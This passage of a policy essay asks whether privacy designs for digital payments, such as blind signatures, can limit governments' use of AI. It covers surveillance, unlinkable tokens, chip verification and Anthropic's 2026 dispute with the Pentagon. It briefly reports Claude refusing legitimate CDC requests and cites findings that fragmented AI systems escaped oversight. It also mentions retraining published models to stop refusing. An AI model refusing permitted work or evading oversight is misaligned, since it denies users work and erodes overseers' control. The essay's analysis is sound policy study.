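Real wallets are less secure than the ideal version. They usually generate many blinding factors from one short random seed, so an attacker who could reverse that process might identify the coins. GNU Taler's original method of giving change relies on a calculation that is very difficult but not impossible, and someone who learned to do it could link the change to the coin the customer spent. Recorded internet traffic between phones and banks could reveal more. Chips for offline payments could also be impossible to secure later. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a similar warning from the NSA about some equipment bought today.

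Newer cryptography may also be unsafe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes researchers using an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, though the attack did not affect any system in use. If such a weakness were discovered early enough, a central bank could recover by replacing its signing keys and asking people to exchange their coins. A signature only has to resist forgery until the bank stops accepting coins signed with that key, which takes about a year in Taler, but an encrypted name has to stay secret for as long as a government might want to punish the payer. Deleting the names after six months would therefore protect people better than a stronger cipher, provided nobody had already copied them.

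## Does the lesson carry over from payments to AI?

The work on private payments is a useful precedent for limiting governments' use of AI if this argument is sound:

1. States exercise power through systems that designers can shape.
2. Design can make an abuse infeasible as well as forbidden.
3. Limits built this way can outlast a government's wish to remove them.
4. AI-enabled state power runs through comparable systems.

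The first premise is well supported for payments, since a central bank learns far more from a ledger entry than from a blindly signed coin. The second is stronger for watching people than for acting against them, since a bank that can't trace a coin can still refuse the customer's next withdrawal. The third is about half true, because a later government can't expose purchases that left no record, but it can replace the system with one that records future purchases.

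Most of the doubt concerns the fourth premise.

### How AI surveillance differs from payments

A payment system can work without identifying the payer. The pharmacy needs its 30 euros and the bank needs to check that the digital coin is genuine, so designers can leave out the customer's name. They can't leave identities out of a face recognition network without making it useless to the police, because its purpose is to identify people.

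A customer takes part in a payment, so her own phone can help hide her name, but someone walking past a camera has no part in the recording and usually can't refuse it. Barez, Friend and colleagues, in *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, want machine learning researchers to work much harder on privacy technology, but they concede that encryption can't stop a government from making cameras mandatory. They also propose tools that people could use without permission, such as software that scrambles faces in images. They expect an arms race, because each new recognition model may defeat earlier tools.

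A government can also run AI by itself, which it can't do with payments because banks and shops have to accept them. Several companies publish capable models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can download these models and retrain them to stop refusing requests. No supplier would see how the police used such a model, or be able to switch it off.

Private payments remove only one source of data. If the customer pays the pharmacy with anonymous coins, the police can still learn nearly everything her bank statement would have shown, apart from the amount, from a camera over the door. They may learn the same from her phone's location. Barez and colleagues describe a Chinese police platform in Xinjiang that combines cameras, wifi data and checkpoint records to flag people as risky. Governments can also buy data. In 2021 the US Defense Intelligence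 Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office that it bought phone location data from brokers and did not think it needed a warrant, even though *Carpenter* had required one for location histories demanded from phone companies. Anonymous payment protects people best when the payment is the only trace, as with an online donation.

AI can also replace officials who might refuse an order. At the US Treasury and the tax agency, senior staff resisted or resigned over access to records, which at least alerted the public. Payment privacy does not affect whether a ministry replaces its analysts with software or an army replaces its soldiers with autonomous weapons. AI may also make payment privacy less durable. Replacing a private payment system with one that tracks people has taken years of work by engineers, some of whom might object. AI agents that write and test software reduce the time needed and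 the number of people who have to agree.

Many payment designs protect privacy by dividing a system among several organisations so that no single one can read the whole record. Dividing an AI system may not give the same protection. Sania and colleagues found that fragmented AI systems could escape oversight because they were decentralised and nobody was clearly accountable. An ordinary surveillance contract may divide responsibility among organisations while still letting one of them read the whole record.

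### Data, chips and suppliers

The obvious reply is that AI still needs data, chips and models, and that somebody controls each of them.

| What a state needs | Who could withhold it | How the state could get around them |
|---|---|---|
| Data | People with private tools, and firms that choose not to collect it | Cameras, data brokers, or a law requiring collection |
| Chips | Manufacturers and the countries where they operate | Chips it already owns, smuggling, or a domestic industry |
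| Models | AI companies | Another supplier, a published model, or an order to cooperate |

The case for withholding data is the strongest, because no model can analyse a record that was never created. For many predictions, a model also needs confirmed examples to learn from, and these may be scarce or unreliable.

Limits on AI chips would restrain the analysis of personal records less than they might seem to, because this work takes much less computing than training a leading model. Only a handful of companies design and manufacture the most advanced chips, so governments can track large shipments, but a state wouldn't need a large shipment to analyse records. Suppose each adult's monthly records come to 1,500 words, and a server with eight AI chips can process 15,000 words a second. One server would need about 58 days to process a month of records for 50 million adults, and 58 servers could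 do it in a day. Those servers would contain 464 chips, far fewer than the clusters that companies use to train their largest models. Analysing continuous video from millions of cameras would take far more chips, so limits might restrain video surveillance better.

All three limits work best against a small state that has to import its technology. The United States and China have large AI industries under their own laws, and they are the states whose use of AI matters most to other countries.

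### Unlinkable tokens for AI services

Privacy technology for payments applies most directly to people's own use of AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about a pregnancy or a protest leaves a record at least as revealing as a bank statement. The company may promise to delete it, but in May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case.

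Blind signatures could separate the customer's account from her questions:

1. She buys 1,000 tokens with her bank card, and the company signs them blind.
2. Her phone attaches an unused token to each question and sends it through a relay, which hides her internet address.
3. The company checks the signature, adds the token to a list of spent ones and answers the question.

The company knows that she is a customer and that some customer asked the question, but it can't tell whether she was the one who asked. Kagi, a paid search engine, has offered its subscribers similar tokens since 2025.

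Apple uses blind signatures in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. It also publishes fingerprints of its server software, and a phone sends requests only to servers whose chips confirm that the server is running a published version. With a central bank ledger, outsiders can't check what software the server runs. Apple's approach partly solves this problem for AI, but users still have to trust the chips, which Apple designs.

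Tokens don't hide what the customer writes. A long conversation may mention her job, her town and her illness, and the company can link all the messages in it because the model needs the earlier ones to answer the later ones. Wen and Li's interviews showed that taking out the names may not be enough. Someone who wants privacy would therefore have to start new conversations often and leave out personal details, which would make the answers less useful.

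Unlinkability also makes it harder to stop dangerous customers. A company might not notice that one person had asked for the parts of a weapon design in 20 separate sessions. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let a user prove she didn't start any session on a blocklist, without revealing which sessions were hers. These credentials would let the company ban someone after it caught one bad request, but wouldn't help it spot a pattern across requests that each looked harmless.

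A more basic limitation is that these tokens protect people who use AI, but not people whom a government uses AI against. The tokens could even leave the second group worse off. Anonymous payment helps citizens because they make the payments, but governments also buy AI services. If a police force could buy unlinkable tokens, the supplier would have no way to enforce a ban on mass surveillance.

### Answering a question without handing over the data

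*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) addresses government access more directly. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces a chosen standard for who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of the paper's examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag contains no bomb without revealing anything else about its contents.

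Suppose police want to know whether a stolen car has passed any of a city's cameras. Normally they would collect the number plate of every passing car and search those records. A structured system could compare encrypted plates with an encrypted list of stolen cars and report only the matches. The paper's five components would apply as follows.

| Component | In the search for stolen cars |
|---|---|
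| Input privacy | The computers compare plates without being able to read them |
| Output privacy | Police can't use the answers to work out where other cars were |
| Input verification | The sightings come from real cameras, and the list from an authorised source |
| Output verification | The computers ran the agreed search and no other |
| Flow governance | Only the agreed people can change the search |

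Output privacy is easy to overlook. If a system reports that 4,213 people attended a protest and that 4,212 people other than Anna attended, it reveals that Anna was there, even though each answer is only a total. To reduce this risk, designers can limit the number of questions or add small random errors to the answers.

Sharing one piece of information usually means sharing others with it, which Trask and colleagues call the bundling problem. A driver's licence shows a bar much more than whether a customer is old enough to drink, and a database of number plates shows the police much more than where one stolen car went. Cryptography can often reveal the answer someone needs without the rest. It also reduces the need for an overseer who sees everything and might misuse it. But the authors accept that nothing can fully prevent people from copying an answer once they have it.

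"Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency" deliberately leaves aside which flows of information are desirable, which is the main question for limiting a state. If the government replaced the list of stolen cars with a list of opposition members, the system would find those members just as efficiently. It might also meet less resistance, since everyone else's movements would stay hidden. Flow governance therefore matters more than the other four components. Like identity escrow, it raises the problem of how to choose several keyholders.

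### ThinThread and Total Information Awareness

American agencies have twice had the chance to build this kind of privacy into tools for analysing large amounts of data.

In the late 1990s a small team at the NSA, including William Binney, built a system called ThinThread to find suspicious patterns in communications. It encrypted the identities of Americans, so analysts would first see only which unnamed people were in contact. They could ask to decrypt a name once they had evidence of a threat. Another component monitored how the analysts used the data.

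Instead of ThinThread, the NSA chose Trailblazer, a much larger project built by contractors, which it later abandoned after spending heavily. Michael Hayden, the agency's director at the time, has written that ThinThread had elegant features but could not handle enough data. Agency lawyers also doubted that encrypting Americans' identities made it legal to collect their communications.

*The Baltimore Sun* reported in 2006 that, after the attacks of September 2001, the NSA used ThinThread's analysis tools in its warrantless surveillance programme without the encryption or the monitoring. The report relies heavily on unnamed officials, and the former staff who have supported it weren't neutral, because they had built ThinThread and lost the argument over it. If the account is accurate, ThinThread's privacy protections were easy to remove because, unlike the blind signatures on a bank's coins,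 they were a separate layer on top of data the NSA already held.

Total Information Awareness began in 2002 at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, under John Poindexter, a former national security adviser. It aimed to find terrorists by searching for patterns in records of travel, communications, purchases and much else. Poindexter expected objections and funded privacy research as part of the programme. A team led by Teresa Lunt at the Palo Alto Research Center worked on a "privacy appliance". This device, placed between the analyst and the database, would hide names, check the analyst's authority, block combinations of questions that might identify someone, and keep a log that was hard to alter. An analyst would need further authorisation to see more.

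After a public outcry, Congress cut off the programme's funding in September 2003, but a classified annex allowed work on some of its tools to continue for foreign intelligence. The journalist Shane Harris reported in 2006 that major components had moved to a research office based at the NSA, but that the privacy research had not. The campaign against the programme therefore seems to have ended the research that might have protected people, while work on some of the search tools continued in secret. Nobody knows whether the appliance would have worked, because the researchers never tested it against a real agency that wanted more access.

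These are only two cases, and both happened around a national emergency. But they fit Barez and colleagues' broader finding that public-sector AI systems almost never come with privacy safeguards switched on.

### Checking what chips have done

Hardware could let outsiders check a promise about AI without reading the secrets involved. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check rules on training large models:

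1. Each chip occasionally stores a fingerprint of the model weights it is working on.
2. The developer keeps a record of every training run.
3. Inspectors read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, and the developer has to show which run produced each one.
4. The inspectors repeat small parts of those runs to check that the records are honest.

The sample can be fairly small. If a developer used 1% of its chips for a secret run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the chips used for it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. This assumes the inspectors know about all the developer's chips.

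Shavit's method checks how a developer trained a model, while the danger in surveillance comes mostly from how an agency uses a finished one. A chip could perhaps sign a record of which model it ran and with what software. But it couldn't determine whether a face in a video belonged to a foreign spy or a local journalist, so it couldn't enforce a law that depended on the difference.

The mechanism would also give whoever controls it a new power. Under some proposals, chips would stop working unless their licences were regularly renewed. A government that issued the licences could withhold them from a newspaper that criticised it or from a foreign rival. Other countries have noticed the risk. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to explain whether its H20 chips contained a back door, which Nvidia denied.

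Designers could reduce the danger by building chips that report on their use but have no shutdown command, and by limiting each report to a yes or no answer to an agreed question. The manufacturer could publish the chips' internal software for outsiders to inspect, and any update could require signatures from several keyholders in different countries. Adding a shutdown command would then require the consent of people whom no single government could easily replace.

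None of this would restrain a state that owned chips without the mechanism or was willing to break it. Offline digital euros face a similar problem from thieves with laboratories, but a government has its own engineers and can spend as long as it likes on the hardware.

Rival states might let each other inspect their chips, as they have with nuclear weapons, because each would get something in return. Trask and colleagues note that researchers working on warhead inspections already borrow ideas from cryptography. Apart from their votes, citizens have less to offer their own government in exchange for access to its computers.

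### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier, tried to keep its own limits on the US government's use of its Claude models. US defence and intelligence agencies have used the models since 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives a detailed history of the company's conflict with the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

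Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

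On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, or he would designate the company a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

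Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a law that Congress wrote to counter sabotage by adversaries. In its original memo, the Pentagon had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it, and the government backed away from the claim. Lin noted that a Pentagon official had written to Amodei "we are very close here" the day after the formal designation. That message fits poorly with the claim that Anthropic was a potential saboteur. Lin struck down the designation and blocked the wider bans, but she accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own AI suppliers.

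By contrast, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), decided on 25 September. According to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026), the majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk, and noted that its built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The judges held that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not Anthropic's views on regulation. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

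On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the decision when Congress's own words pointed elsewhere. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, given how often it has reversed rulings that favoured the president. The September ruling was still in force then.

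The two courts, which seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could control Claude, were partly describing different limits. The ban on mass surveillance was only a contract term. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the ban, so the ban was even weaker than the soft privacy of a bank, which at least sees its own records. Claude's trained refusals are a technical limit, but an imprecise one. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which has good reasons to ask about diseases, and Anthropic had to work with the government to fix this.

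Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to restrict the government and keep its contract. Lin's ruling protects a company from punishment for what it says, while the D.C. Circuit treated effective restrictions as part of the case for excluding the company. A company that built a surveillance ban more firmly into its model might therefore find the model harder to sell to the Pentagon. Anthropic kept its promise, at a cost it estimates in the billions of dollars. But Hegseth had told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

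### Who should hold a limit on the state

The government has a serious objection to supplier control. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeal, argues that a company can't expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can't remove a company's chief executive as they can a president. The Pentagon also claimed that Anthropic had wanted officials to phone it in real time for exceptions to its rules. If true, that would be dangerous in a battle, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

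Payments offer a reason to sympathise with the government here. Banks have closed the accounts of lawful charities without explanation, and few people would want a card company to decide which legal purchases are acceptable. The owners of an AI company could change their minds, sell the company, or use their veto to win better terms. A supplier that refuses to help with mass surveillance might later refuse to help with something most voters want.

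But "lawful" is a weak standard when the government has much influence over what the law permits. Russian investigators acted lawfully when they traced donations to Navalny's foundation. American law allows agencies to buy some data that they would need a warrant to demand, so a rule permitting all lawful uses could allow much of what Anthropic wanted to prevent.

| Who holds the limit | Advantage | Weakness |
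|---|---|---|
| The AI company | It knows how its model fails | Nobody elected it, and the government can replace it |
| The agency using the model | It can act quickly and knows the situation | It can lift its own restriction |
| The legislature | Voters choose it, and it acts in public | It is slow and can't supervise each use |
| Judges or several keyholders | They can examine individual cases | They may be slow, and a government may appoint its allies |

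The best choice probably differs between autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic refused. A crew under missile attack can't wait for a keyholder, so limits on autonomous weapons have to apply mostly before anyone deploys them, through testing and rules about where they may operate. A search of Americans' records can usually wait several hours for a judge. Outside approval is therefore much less of a burden in domestic surveillance than in combat, and the objection about failed military operations is weaker there.

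A legislature could ban the bulk analysis of citizens' records without a court order, and require agencies to keep those records encrypted. Agencies could get the key only if a judge and an independent inspector both approved a search. An AI company could supply the model without holding any part of the key, so it could not veto a search. This would be harder to evade than Anthropic's contract, because an agency that switched suppliers would still need the key.

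An agency could evade it by keeping a second copy of the records and analysing them with a published model. The law would have to forbid such copies, and inspectors would need the right to enter classified sites to look for them. In the example above, inspectors would be looking for 58 servers, which could fit in one room.
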